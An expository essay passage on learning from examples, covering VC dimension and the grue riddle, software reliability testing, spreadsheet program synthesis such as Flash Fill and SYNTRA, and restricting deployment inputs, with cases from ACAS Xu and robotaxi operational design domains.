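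Goodman's own grue rules are harmless by this measure. "Green before t, blue from t on" is a threshold rule about dates, so the class of all such rules, one for every t, has a VC dimension of 1. A builder who samples fairly across the whole period can admit them all and still learn from a modest number of examples. If she admits rules that start with green and switch up to k times, the VC dimension is k. If she sets no limit on the switches, her class shatters every finite set of dates, meaning that it contains a rule for every pattern of green and blue on those dates, and its VC dimension is infinite. A class that contains every grue-like rule has the same problem, because for any set of examples it includes rules that fit them and give any outputs we like elsewhere.

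Limiting the inputs makes the VC dimension finite, but that alone doesn't help. On three thousand invoices, the class of all yes-or-no labellings has a VC dimension of 3,000. To expect an error rate of 1 percent, the builder would need the right answers for 2,940 invoices and could guess the other 60, getting about half of them wrong. The limit helps more if she has already restricted the rules. She then needs examples only to separate rules that differ on D, so for the small company, A, B and C count as one rule.

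### Steel's answer to the riddle

VC dimension also appears in an answer to Goodman that doesn't involve error rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes someone who examines emeralds one at a time, knowing only that either all are green or all are grue for some switching time t. The natural method is to conjecture "all green" until a blue emerald appears, then conjecture the grue rule that switches at that point. This method eventually reaches the right answer whichever possibility is true. A gruesome method always predicts that the next emerald will be blue, so if all emeralds are green, it never settles on the truth.

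The natural method also changes its conjecture at most once. Someone who starts with a particular grue rule may have to abandon it for "all green" when the switch fails to happen, and then abandon "all green" when a later emerald is blue. In *Mind changes and testability*, the philosopher Daniel Steel proves that, for a family of problems that includes Goodman's, a reliable method minimizes the maximum number of mind changes if and only if it always picks its conjecture from the set of rules with the lowest VC dimension that still fits the data. The set containing only "all green" has a VC dimension of 0 and the set of grue rules has a VC dimension of 1, so such a method conjectures "all green" before any grue rule.

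This argument treats the two vocabularies alike, and a native speaker of grue would have to accept it. But its conclusion depends on which possibilities are open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Oliver Schulte and David Chart described versions of the riddle in which the same reasoning favours projecting "grue" from a run of green emeralds.

The argument also depends on the learner continuing to see the right answers. A person watching emeralds will correct herself at the first blue one, but an invoice program that nobody checks will keep making the same mistake. Steel's result is a good reason to try green before grue, but it puts no limit on how many invoices the program will misread next year.

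### Does the theory favour simple rules?

Some learning theorists think these bounds vindicate Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple hypotheses. They reason that there are few short programs, so a short program that fits many random examples probably doesn't fit them by luck. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* calls the result a formal justification of the principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

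However, the bound depends on the number of programs on the list, not their length. Judea Pearl pointed this out in a 1978 paper linking simplicity with credibility, remarking that simplicity had been incidental to his analysis. Daniel Herrmann has since described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that chooses from a small class of complicated hypotheses and gets a parallel guarantee. If our builder picked 2³⁰ programs of a million bits each by tossing coins, she would still need 2,380 examples, though she would be very unlikely to find a program that fitted them. Whether a program is short also depends on the language we write it in, as with Scorzato's symbol.

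Sterkenburg accepts these points and defends a more modest claim, which treats simplicity as a property of classes of rules, not of single rules. The VC dimension of a class doesn't depend on how we write its members down. A person comes to a learning problem with some prior knowledge and wants a method that is good relative to that knowledge. Only a class with finite VC dimension guarantees this, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. She therefore has a reason to express what she knows as the simplest class she can. But her knowledge limits how simple that class can be, because the simplest class contains a single rule, and she could choose it only if she had nothing left to learn.

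Pedro Domingos complained in 1999 that learning theory offers no guidance on which hypothesis class to select. Sterkenburg agrees, but replies that inquiry always starts from beliefs we do not currently doubt, so the useful question is how to improve on them. Zhao, however, holds that the problem of induction "resurfaces at a deeper level" when we ask whether the class is suitable, and also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a class has finite VC dimension. Scorzato treats the new riddle as a puzzle about our inability to explain our own assumptions. By that standard, learning theory leaves the riddle unsolved, because the theory can be applied only after those assumptions have been made.

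This is less of a problem for the builder than for the philosopher. Zhao's theorem doesn't affect her, because her list is finite. More importantly, the four-step argument doesn't assume that the intended rule is on the list. If she has chosen a bad list, probably no program on it will match all 2,380 examples, and she will know that she has failed. She goes wrong only if she then keeps inventing programs until one fits, because she is then choosing the list based on the examples, and the list of all the programs she might have invented could be far longer than 2³⁰. To avoid this, she can rank several lists in advance and divide her 5 percent risk among them. Structural risk minimisation, which Sterkenburg describes, is a more general version of this method.

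### Errors too rare to show up

The error-rate form of the reply limits only the average error, and small random samples usually miss rare exceptions. For instance, five examples drawn at random from fifty inputs will miss a single exception 90 percent of the time.

Larger samples can still miss rarer exceptions. A program that is wrong on 0.05 percent of inputs will pass 3,000 random tests with probability 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. In a million uses, it would make about 500 errors.

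If the builder has already chosen a single program, |H| is 1 and ln|H| is 0, so the bound at 95 percent confidence is ln(20)/n. Since ln(20) is about 3, this gives what statisticians call the rule of three. After n random tests without a failure, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

| Random tests, no failures | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows in a million uses |
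|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row shows that checking a program takes far fewer examples than choosing one by random examples alone. The builder can find a program from three examples by any method she likes, including a preference for simple rules that she can't defend, and then test it on 300 fresh inputs. This gives her the same 1 percent limit that required 2,380 examples before. But she must settle on the program before drawing the tests, and if it fails and she tries another, she should draw new tests and allow for the extra attempt. The user also has to supply the right output for each test, so specifying the task now takes 303 examples rather than three.

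The builder can also test specifically for the errors that matter. If she worries about refunds, she can draw 300 invoices from those marked "-R" and bound the error rate on refunds at 1 percent, which a test on all invoices together would not do. She can do this only for kinds of input she has thought of.

The 95 percent describes only the builder's procedure, which would mislead her in at most one draw of examples in twenty. Once she has drawn her examples, she cannot tell from them whether hers is one of the misleading draws. Strevens similarly objects that learning theory, taken as a philosophy of induction, justifies methods but not the particular conclusions they deliver. In his example, a theorist of this school can tell a traveller about to board an aircraft only that our current aerodynamics came from a method that will eventually reach the truth.

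### When one error is grave

If a thousand of a million spreadsheet cells contain errors, and each error takes someone a minute to notice and correct, fixing them all takes about seventeen hours, far less than filling in a million cells by hand. The harm here is roughly proportional to the number of errors, so limiting the average error rate limits the harm. This is no longer true when a single error can do more harm than all the correct outputs do good.

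In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing such cases would require. Designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the 10⁻⁹ target for ten hours fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. To see one failure, testers would expect to run a single copy for more than a million years, or ten thousand copies for 114 years.

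Software that seldom receives an input is easier to test. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run at a tenth of a second per input, would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. The invoice program also receives inputs infrequently. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. When the task is specified only by examples, a person has to do this. At ten seconds per output, checking 3,000 tests would take her a little over eight hours. Checking three billion, enough for an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per input, would take about 950 years without a break.

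Correcting mistakes as they appear and adding each to the examples would probably still take too long. Butler and Finelli examine data from an earlier experiment in which programmers repaired bugs in much the same way. In one program the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued and the program ran ten inputs a second, it would meet the ten-hour target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Frequent errors appear first, and each one left is harder to find. Similarly, new examples should quickly eliminate grue-like rules that often go wrong, while those with the rarest errors should survive longest.

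Another apparent shortcut is to run several programs and take a majority vote, but this works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same inputs. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Surviving programs seem likely to fail together even more often, because the same examples selected all of them. Programs A and B, for instance, both fail on every "-R" invoice.

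Other specialists have reached similar or slightly more hopeful conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that it is always practical. He also warns that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These conclusions are compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which is about extremely low failure rates. A builder can show by testing that her program errs less than once in a thousand inputs, and with more testing, less than once in ten thousand.

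For anything much stricter, she needs something other than random tests. If the deployment set is small, she can check every member. Otherwise the usual alternative is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. But if the examples are the whole specification, they can prove only that the program reproduces the examples, which she already knew. To prove more, she would have to write down at least some requirement for inputs she has not tried, such as that two valves must never be open at the same time. This requirement needs no model of human minds, so it is compatible with the reason for avoiding ordinary language, but she would no longer be specifying the task by examples alone.

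## How do programming-by-example systems use the inputs they will meet?

A builder who cannot see a program's future inputs relies on random tests, but someone filling in a spreadsheet column can see all of them because the remaining rows are already on the screen. People who program by example therefore already apply the bounded deployment reply in practice, mostly because it saves them work.

### Programs nobody needs to tell apart

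Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, recounts an exchange on an Excel help forum. A user wanted to extract phone numbers such as "865-000-0000" from long, untidy strings, and sent an expert a few examples. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first "]", which failed on a row with no bracket. His second took three characters before the first hyphen and eight after it, which failed on a row containing "GEDA-MARY". His third looked for any three characters, a hyphen, any three characters, a hyphen and any four characters. It worked on every row, and the exchange ended.

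The expert could instead have required every character between the hyphens to be a digit, or the first three to be 865. These different rules may give the same output on every row the user has. Gulwani concludes that a synthesiser, the software that writes programs from examples, can stop narrowing its candidates once the remaining programs are equivalent on the finite number of inputs in the spreadsheet. This is the exact form of the reply, with the spreadsheet's rows as the deployment set D. The program that requires 865 would fail on the first customer from another area, but the spreadsheet contains no such customer.

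Gulwani's method became Flash Fill. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) describes Flash Fill as a tool for people who care about its behaviour on a small number of rows and not about the program. They can look down the column and correct any mistakes. Nobody can do this reliably with ten thousand rows. The paper quotes a warning from John Walkenbach, who wrote well-known Excel textbooks and expected many users to glance at a few filled cells and assume the rest were right. So a complete list of the inputs helps only if the software can also direct the user to the doubtful ones.

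### Storing and ranking the survivors

To find the doubtful rows, the software has to keep track of the programs that still fit the examples. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) report in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* that a typical language for transforming data may contain up to 10²⁰ programs that fit a single example. Le and colleagues mention sets of up to 10⁵⁰ programs.

No computer could list that many programs, so Gulwani's method stores the parts they share. The output "0173", for example, has ten substrings, from single characters up to the whole string. For each substring, the software records every expression that would produce it from the input, for instance by copying the text between two hyphens. A program consists of a series of substrings that spells out the full output, with one expression chosen for each. If each substring had ten expressions, the software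 would store 100 expressions, which would combine into 10 × 11³ = 13,310 programs. When the user supplies a second example, the software builds a second structure and keeps only the programs that appear in both.

The software still has to choose one of the remaining programs to run. In Gulwani's early ranking, programs place higher if they have fewer parts, and if they find a position by the surrounding text rather than by counting characters from one end. That would put Program A, which returns the last four characters of an invoice number, below B and C. He admits that some of these preferences are subjective.

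Gulwani and Jain measured how much ranking helps on 640 tasks, counting a program as correct if it gave the right output on all of the task's other inputs. With one example, a correct program came first in 22 percent of tasks under a random ranker, 37 percent under a ranker that preferred the shortest program, and 65 percent under a ranker trained on about a hundred other tasks. With two examples, the figures were 60, 69 and 81 percent. The trained ranker did about as well with one example as the other two did with two.

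A ranker can also use the outputs each program would produce on the remaining rows. In the bibliographic example, extracting the last number gives a column of plausible years, while extracting the first gives a mixture. Gulwani and Jain describe work by Kevin Ellis and Gulwani that ranks programs higher when their outputs are more uniform, using features such as whether an output looks like a year or a person's name. This ranker uses the deployment set, but it also depends on someone having chosen years and names as categories worth looking for.

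### Learning from rows without answers

BlinkFill (Singh, 2016) uses the unfilled rows earlier, while it is still searching for programs. In one of Singh's cases, a user has a column of medical billing codes, some of which lack a closing bracket: "[CPT-00350", "[CPT-00340", "[CPT-11536]" and "[CPT-115]". She enters "[CPT-00350]" as the output for the first row. From this example, Flash Fill infers that it should add a bracket to every code, which leaves the last two with two closing brackets each. BlinkFill first looks for patterns that all the rows share and finds that each begins with "[CPT-" followed by digits. It then writes a program that copies everything up to the last digit and adds a bracket, which gives the correct output for all four rows.

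The other rows affect BlinkFill's choice of program only because it builds programs from patterns common to the whole column and prefers those with the most matching text around them. It assumes, in effect, that whatever the rows have in common is relevant to what the user wants. The rows do not logically rule out Flash Fill's program, because the user has not said what their outputs should be.

On average, the assumption reduces the number of examples needed. Singh compared BlinkFill with a version of Flash Fill that had no conditionals or loops, since BlinkFill has neither. Over 207 tasks, BlinkFill needed an average of 1.27 examples, and the restricted Flash Fill needed 1.53. BlinkFill needed fewer examples on 44 tasks and more on six.

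Singh also describes a case where the assumption leads to an error. A user wants to turn "457 5th St S, Seattle, WA 98111" into "from Seattle". BlinkFill starts copying at the third space from the end, because that position has a longer shared context than the comma before the city. For an address in Los Angeles, it therefore returns "from Angeles". BlinkFill makes this error even though it had the Los Angeles address in advance, and a second example corrects it.

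### Finding the row to ask about

Gulwani's prototype, an Excel add-in called QuickCode, runs every program consistent with the user's examples on each row. If they all give the same output, it fills in the cell. If they give different outputs, it fills in the top-ranked one and highlights the cell so the user knows to check it. If none gives any output, it prints "??".

A distinguishing input is a row on which programs that fit the user's examples disagree. Some earlier software generated such inputs to separate any two programs that differed on even one possible input. Gulwani rejects this for spreadsheets because it would make the user choose between programs that give the same output on every row she has.

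If the candidates include a program that matches the intended rule on every row of D, and the user answers correctly, her answers never eliminate that program. So once all the remaining candidates agree on every row, they all match the intended rule on the whole of D.

This argument does not depend on the fair-sample assumption. The user can take all her examples from the 2024 folder, and the questions will make up for the unrepresentative sample. The argument does require a complete list of the inputs and a correct program among the candidates. The second condition can fail without warning. Suppose a clerk once renumbered one invoice by hand and the user wants the new number. If no candidate makes that exception, they will all produce the same wrong output, and the software will not highlight the row.

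The condition is also harder to check when the software samples programs. Le and colleagues examine 2,000 surviving programs at a time, and more recent systems often examine a few dozen. Agreement among a few dozen programs is much weaker evidence than agreement among all the programs in a language.

If several rows are in doubt, some are more useful to ask about than others. Suppose the closed archive contains refunds marked "-R", none of which is among the twenty examples. The candidates are A, B, C and the program that reverses the digits of every invoice after 2024. The last column below shows how many programs the user's answer would eliminate in the worst case, assuming one of the four is right.

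| Invoice | A | B | C | Reversing program | Eliminated at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INV-2024-0381 | 0381 | 0381 | 0381 | 0381 | 0 |
| INV-2025-0173 | 0173 | 0173 | 0173 | 3710 | 1 |
| INV-2024-0412-R | 12-R | 0412-R | 0412 | 0412 | 2 |
| INV-2025-0268-R | 68-R | 0268-R | 0268 | 8620 | 3 |

The best row to ask about is the 2025 refund, because any of the four answers leaves just one program.

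Tiwari and colleagues weight the surviving programs by how likely each is to be the intended one, rather than considering the worst case, and ask about the row whose output is most uncertain. They also show that finding the shortest plan of questions is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method that works in every case. In practice, programmers settle for choosing the best next question each time.

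Both approaches require a list of possible questions. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (2022) criticizes earlier work for assuming that software can list them all, which is unrealistic for complicated inputs. The assumption is true when the deployment set is known and finite.

### SYNTRA

Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, combine these ideas in a system called SYNTRA. They cite Vapnik's advice against solving a more general problem than necessary, and say that their main concern is whether a program is right on the known inputs, not whether it is right in general. SYNTRA works as follows:

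1. A language model writes candidate programs. In the basic version, it proposes four different algorithms at a time, eight times over, and turns each into Python, which gives 32 programs.
2. SYNTRA keeps the programs that reproduce the examples.
3. It runs each of these on all the known inputs and records the outputs.
4. It merges programs whose outputs are identical on every known input.
5. If more than one candidate remains, it picks the input where the answer will eliminate the most candidates in the worst case, as in the invoice table.
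6. A second language model, usually a stronger one, sees the examples, the chosen input and the candidates' outputs, and selects the output it judges most plausible. SYNTRA drops every candidate that gives a different output, then returns to step 5.

Lee and colleagues tested SYNTRA on three main benchmarks, with one example per task. Playgol contains string transformations like those in a spreadsheet. MBPP+ contains Python programming problems that also come with an English description, so they are not specified by example alone. 1D-ARC contains visual puzzles on a single row of coloured cells. A task counted as solved only if every known input received the right output.

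The main results cover only tasks where the candidates included both a right and a wrong set of outputs, since otherwise there is nothing to choose. There were 119 such tasks from Playgol, 149 from MBPP+ and 124 from 1D-ARC. The paper also reports results on the full benchmarks. The table compares SYNTRA with picking a surviving program at random.

| Benchmark | Filtered tasks: random survivor | Filtered tasks: SYNTRA | All tasks: random survivor | All tasks: SYNTRA |
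|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playgol | 66.6% | 93.3% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| MBPP+ | 70.6% | 85.9% | 64.8% | 72.4% |
| 1D-ARC | 24.0% | 71.8% | 16.7% | 49.4% |

The gains across all tasks are smaller, but they better reflect what a user would experience. On Playgol, the gain falls from 26.7 percentage points to 9.8. SYNTRA cannot help when the first model writes no correct program, and it is unnecessary when the surviving programs already agree on the right outputs. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

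One comparison measures the effect of the first language model's preference among rules. Merging the programs with identical outputs and then picking one of the merged candidates at random lowered accuracy on the filtered Playgol tasks from 66.6 to 37.6 percent. The model evidently writes correct programs more often than it writes any particular wrong one, and merging discards this information. The counting argument about the drawer of invoices likewise gave every surviving pattern of outputs equal weight. A real synthesiser does considerably better than equal weighting, but only because of a bias that nobody specified.

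A majority vote among the programs would exploit that bias without any questions. Lee and colleagues tried this on the full benchmarks, using programs sampled in a simpler way, and it achieved little. Voting raised accuracy on Playgol from 76.9 to 77.5 percent, while SYNTRA reached 82.5 percent with the same kind of programs. On MBPP+, voting lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Lee and colleagues also tested the chosen programs on inputs withheld from SYNTRA. For each MBPP+ task, they set aside ten of the fifty test inputs and gave SYNTRA between five and forty of the others. Accuracy on the withheld inputs rose with the number SYNTRA was given, and with twenty or more it came close to the 85.9 percent in the main results. This is encouraging for a user who expects a few extra rows next week, but the withheld inputs came from the same pool as the others, so the experiment does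 not test the programs on new kinds of rows.

*Once Upon an Input* (2025) narrows the deployment set further with a method that writes a separate program for each input, so no program has to be general. As the drawer of invoices showed, shrinking the deployment set to one input does not make a program more likely to be right on that input. The method therefore needs another standard for judging programs, and the paper suggests a probabilistic prior as one option.

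### The language model's part

SYNTRA's choices in step 6 depend on what Lee and colleagues call the "common sense and world knowledge" of language models. In one Playgol task, the example extracts "Belgium" from a conference listing. Given a listing for Corvallis, Oregon, some of the surviving programs return "OR", some return "USA" and some return nothing. The language model picks "USA", presumably because Belgium is a country and Oregon is not, a fact that the single example does not contain.

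The model fails when world knowledge is irrelevant. In another task, the input is a meaningless string beginning "worCiq" and the output is "wor". The intended rule is to copy everything before the first capital letter, but copying the first three characters also fits. Invoice numbers have a similar length ambiguity. For a second string, beginning "htvpA", the language model selected "htv" when the right answer was "htvp", which eliminated the correct program. Lee and colleagues say it would be better to ask the user in such cases.

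SYNTRA's successes are a bigger problem for a builder who wants to avoid models of humans, because SYNTRA uses language models both to write the programs and to choose among them. Language models learn this kind of common sense from human writing, so they are not the human-free tools that Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

The finished product is a short Python function that contains no model of anybody, and it has the advantage that an engineer can read it and run it in isolation. But the language model has still decided what the function does on every disputed row. If the worry is that a system with a model of humans will produce whatever looks right to people, choosing an output for its plausibility does little to remove that worry.

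Language models may also struggle to write programs from examples when the task is unusual. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, tested them on lists, strings and an uncommon kind of graphics programming. Pretrained models were not effective, but further training improved performance a great deal, provided the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025), which tries to recover laws of sound change from examples, relies on the same finding.

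The first part of that finding is probably out of date. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a random surviving program from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, solved 82.8 percent of all Playgol tasks from one example each, and SYNTRA raised this to 89.8 percent. The second part matters more for the reply because it concerns the distribution of tasks, whereas a bound on deployment concerns the distribution of inputs within one task. A builder may know every row of her spreadsheet and still have a task unlike any the language model was trained on. If her system serves a single subject area, she can train the synthesiser on tasks from that area, but she must then assume that her next task resembles the earlier ones.

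### Asking the user instead

The builder does not need a language model. Gulwani's method searches a small programming language directly, and the user can answer each question herself by supplying one more output, so the specification still consists only of examples. Whether this is practical depends on how many questions she has to answer.

A person could take the place of SYNTRA's second model, so its results give a rough estimate of how many questions a person would have to answer. After filtering, SYNTRA used 131 questions for 119 Playgol tasks, 164 for 149 MBPP+ tasks and 159 for 124 1D-ARC tasks, or between 1.1 and 1.3 per task. These tasks had at most ten known inputs each. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of inputs to forty on MBPP+, the number of questions grew more slowly than the number of inputs.

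Le and colleagues studied asking users questions, using 457 text transformation tasks for Flash Fill. With their version, the user had to inspect one row in 337 tasks, two rows in 94, three rows in 25, and never more than five. Two tasks ended with a wrong program, and 113 involved between one and four unnecessary questions. The software stopped asking when its score for the best remaining question fell below a threshold. Le and colleagues had set that threshold using the same 457 tasks, so the software might do slightly worse on new ones.

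Users also make mistakes, and a wrong answer can eliminate the right program. Gulwani's software offers some protection. In one case, a user converting full names to a first name and an initial typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. Her other examples fitted a simple rule and this one did not, so the software suggested "Kimberly, J." instead. It could do this only because her other examples agreed with each other.

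In the best case, each answer eliminates half the remaining programs, so thirty well-chosen questions reduce a billion candidates to one. That program would be right on every known input, provided that a right program was among the candidates. By comparison, the builder needed about 2,380 random examples and still had to tolerate some errors.

In the worst case, though, answering questions is no better than doing the work by hand. Suppose the candidates include Program C and, for each of the 2,980 archive invoices that are not among the examples, a grue-like rival that behaves like C on every invoice except that one. If the user wants C, each answer eliminates exactly one rival, so she must answer 2,980 questions. The experiments could use few questions because the synthesisers hardly ever generate such programs. Either their languages cannot express them briefly, or a language model trained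 on human code seldom produces them.

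## Can a system be kept to the inputs it was planned for?

The rows of a spreadsheet already exist when the user asks for a program. Most other systems receive their inputs after the builder has finished, so at first the deployment set is only a plan, and something has to restrict the system to the planned inputs. One option is an input gate, a check that each input must pass before the system acts on it. Builders also rely on fences, the choice of where to install a machine, and rules about how people may use it.

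### From closed lists to rules of use

These bounds differ mostly in how much they leave to people and to chance. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Bound | What enforces it | What slips past |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of inputs | The program looks up each input and refuses any that is not listed | A listed input whose right output has changed |
| Formal input language | A checker tests the form of each input | A well-formed input with an unexpected meaning |
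| Numeric ranges | A comparison with a lower and an upper limit | Untried values within the limits, and odd combinations of them |
| Physical or geographic limit | A wall, or software that tracks position | Unplanned events inside the boundary |
| Rule about permitted use | People's compliance, and penalties afterwards | Any use by someone who ignores the rule |

The archive of three thousand invoices is a closed list, so the builder can make the program refuse any number not in it and can run every candidate program on the whole list before anyone uses one. Little can go wrong after that unless the accounts department changes its requirements, for example by asking for leading zeros to be dropped.

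The builder cannot list next year's invoices, but she can describe what their numbers should look like. Suppose her gate admits only "INV-", a year from 2024 to 2029, a hyphen and exactly four digits. It sends "INV-2025-10000" and "INV-2025-0173-R", the kinds of number on which Programs A, B and C gave different outputs, to a clerk, so the program won't misread such numbers if the company issues them. Six years with 10,000 numbers each make 60,000 admissible strings, and a computer can quickly confirm that A, B and C agree on all of them. If the user means any one of the three, the exact form of the reply applies, even though the builder doesn't know which of the 60,000 numbers the company will use. The gate does not rule out the program that reverses digits after 2024, so she still has to exclude it by other means.

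Checking that an input falls within a numeric range is just as easy, but the range contains far too many values for the builder to try them all. She needs either a proof that covers the whole range or a way to round inputs to a grid small enough to test in full.

A physical limit controls where a machine goes but does much less to control what it meets there. A wire buried around the lawn keeps a robot lawnmower in the garden, but the mower may still come across a hedgehog or a sleeping child. A notice telling staff to use the invoice program only for the company's own invoices is weaker still, since it works only on people who read and follow it.

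### What a gate cannot control

Suppose the company buys a smaller firm whose invoice numbers have the same format but a different meaning. In the smaller firm's "INV-2026-3017", the 3 stands for a branch, and the user wants only "017". The gate lets the number through because its format is correct, and A, B and C all return "3017".

A better program would not help, because the parent company may also issue an "INV-2026-3017", for which the user wants all four digits. The right output now depends on who issued the invoice. The input does not record this, so no rule from invoice numbers to outputs is right in both cases. The builder could add the issuer's name to the input, but only if somebody tells her about the takeover.

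A gate also doesn't control how often each admitted input occurs. Suppose the builder allows an optional "-R" and installs Program A, which gets every refund wrong. If a faulty product then raises refunds from one invoice in two hundred to one in five, the error rate rises from 0.5 to 20 percent, though the gate admits the same strings as before.

If a program is wrong on some admitted inputs and right on others, its error rate even with the gate in place could be anything from zero to 100 percent, depending on how often each input occurs. If it is right on all of them, their frequency makes no difference. A gate can therefore support the exact form of the reply, but the error-rate form also needs an assumption about the mix of inputs. The builder could make the gate admit at most ten refund requests a day, but someone would still have to handle the rest.

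Checks on single values also miss combinations. A heating controller might cope with every outdoor temperature and wind speed in its range separately, yet fail in a freezing gale. The builder can add a check on the pair if she thinks of it. Sequences are harder to control, because a system that acts on the world helps determine its own later inputs, and each input may look normal on its own.

### Proofs about an aircraft system

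ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, comes close to the best case for bounded deployment. It has only seven inputs: the distance and angle to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's own previous advice. Its five outputs are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed.

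Engineers computed the advice for millions of situations in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because that much memory is a concern on certified aircraft hardware, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes. The table is in effect a very long list of examples. The networks also have to handle the situations between its entries, where nothing in the table prevents grue-like behaviour.

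Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that simulations of 1.5 million encounters could not rule out such behaviour. Their method takes a property, such as "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn", and searches the permitted ranges for an input that violates it. If the search proves that there is none, the property holds for every input in those ranges, including untested ones.

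Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One about an intruder on the left held, and two about an intruder directly ahead held on all 42 networks checked. Another property failed because a network contradicted the table, as simulations had also shown. One failed on 35 networks, though the researchers eventually judged the behaviour acceptable. The search ran out of time on one property, and on four of the 45 networks for another.

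These proofs ruled out many possible errors, but they required written properties in addition to the examples. They also relied on floating-point arithmetic, so the software could not fully guarantee its results because of rounding errors. The proofs covered only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to establish whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

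*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) covers the ranges more simply, by rounding each input to a value in the table before the network receives it. For a given previous advice and time to loss of separation, this turns the ranges back into a closed list of 860,672 possible situations, and a computer can run the network on all of them in under a second.

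Jia and Rinard trained their own networks because regulations prevented the original researchers from sharing their data. The better of the two gave the same advice as the table in 98.5 percent of situations and different advice in about 12,600, even though the table had supplied the right answer for every one. These errors come from compressing the table, and more examples on the grid would not have helped. But because the list of situations is closed, an engineer can find each error and decide whether it matters.

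Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for near collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart and at the same height. They assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to its advice and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They allowed every speed in the ranges for which the networks had been trained, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft. The search usually found a near collision in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

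Every input in these encounters was within its permitted range, so a gate that checked each input separately would have admitted them all. The problem was the sequence of inputs, which the system's own advice had helped to produce.

Narrowing the ranges did help. With the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system with rounded inputs was safe under their assumptions. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original version. The proof leaves out most ordinary flying, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. Random testing would have been a poor guide to the speeds at which collisions could occur. In 150 million simulated encounters of the same type as the one at 964 feet per second, no aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second collided.

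### Robotaxis and their permitted area

Nobody can reduce what a driverless car's cameras might record to a grid that a computer could search. Manufacturers instead specify the conditions in which the automated driving system is designed to work, called its operational design domain. The usual definition, from the engineering standard SAE J3016, includes limits on geography, weather, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) grants that it is impossible to list every driving situation these limits allow.

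*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that another standard, ISO 34503, separates the conditions a vehicle can handle from its "target operational domain", the conditions in which it will operate. The bounded deployment reply works only if the vehicle can handle every condition in its target domain.

The outcome also depends on how engineers treat conditions their description leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a format called OpenODD, which lets them choose between a restrictive mode, where anything unmentioned is outside the domain, and a permissive mode, where anything unmentioned is inside. The restrictive mode is safer, but it keeps a car out of an unmentioned condition only if something detects that condition in time. Combinations of conditions can also be a problem. According to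 *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), one very detailed framework cannot express limits on them, so it could not represent "rain or darkness, but not both".

Regulators have adopted the idea. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A draft of the rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In California, a manufacturer must name the domain when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit, and needs the department's approval before extending the area.

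Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had such a permit for San Francisco when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city on a Saturday in December 2025. Its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, and Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing, and so many did so at once that the requests backed up. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its fleet to pull over.

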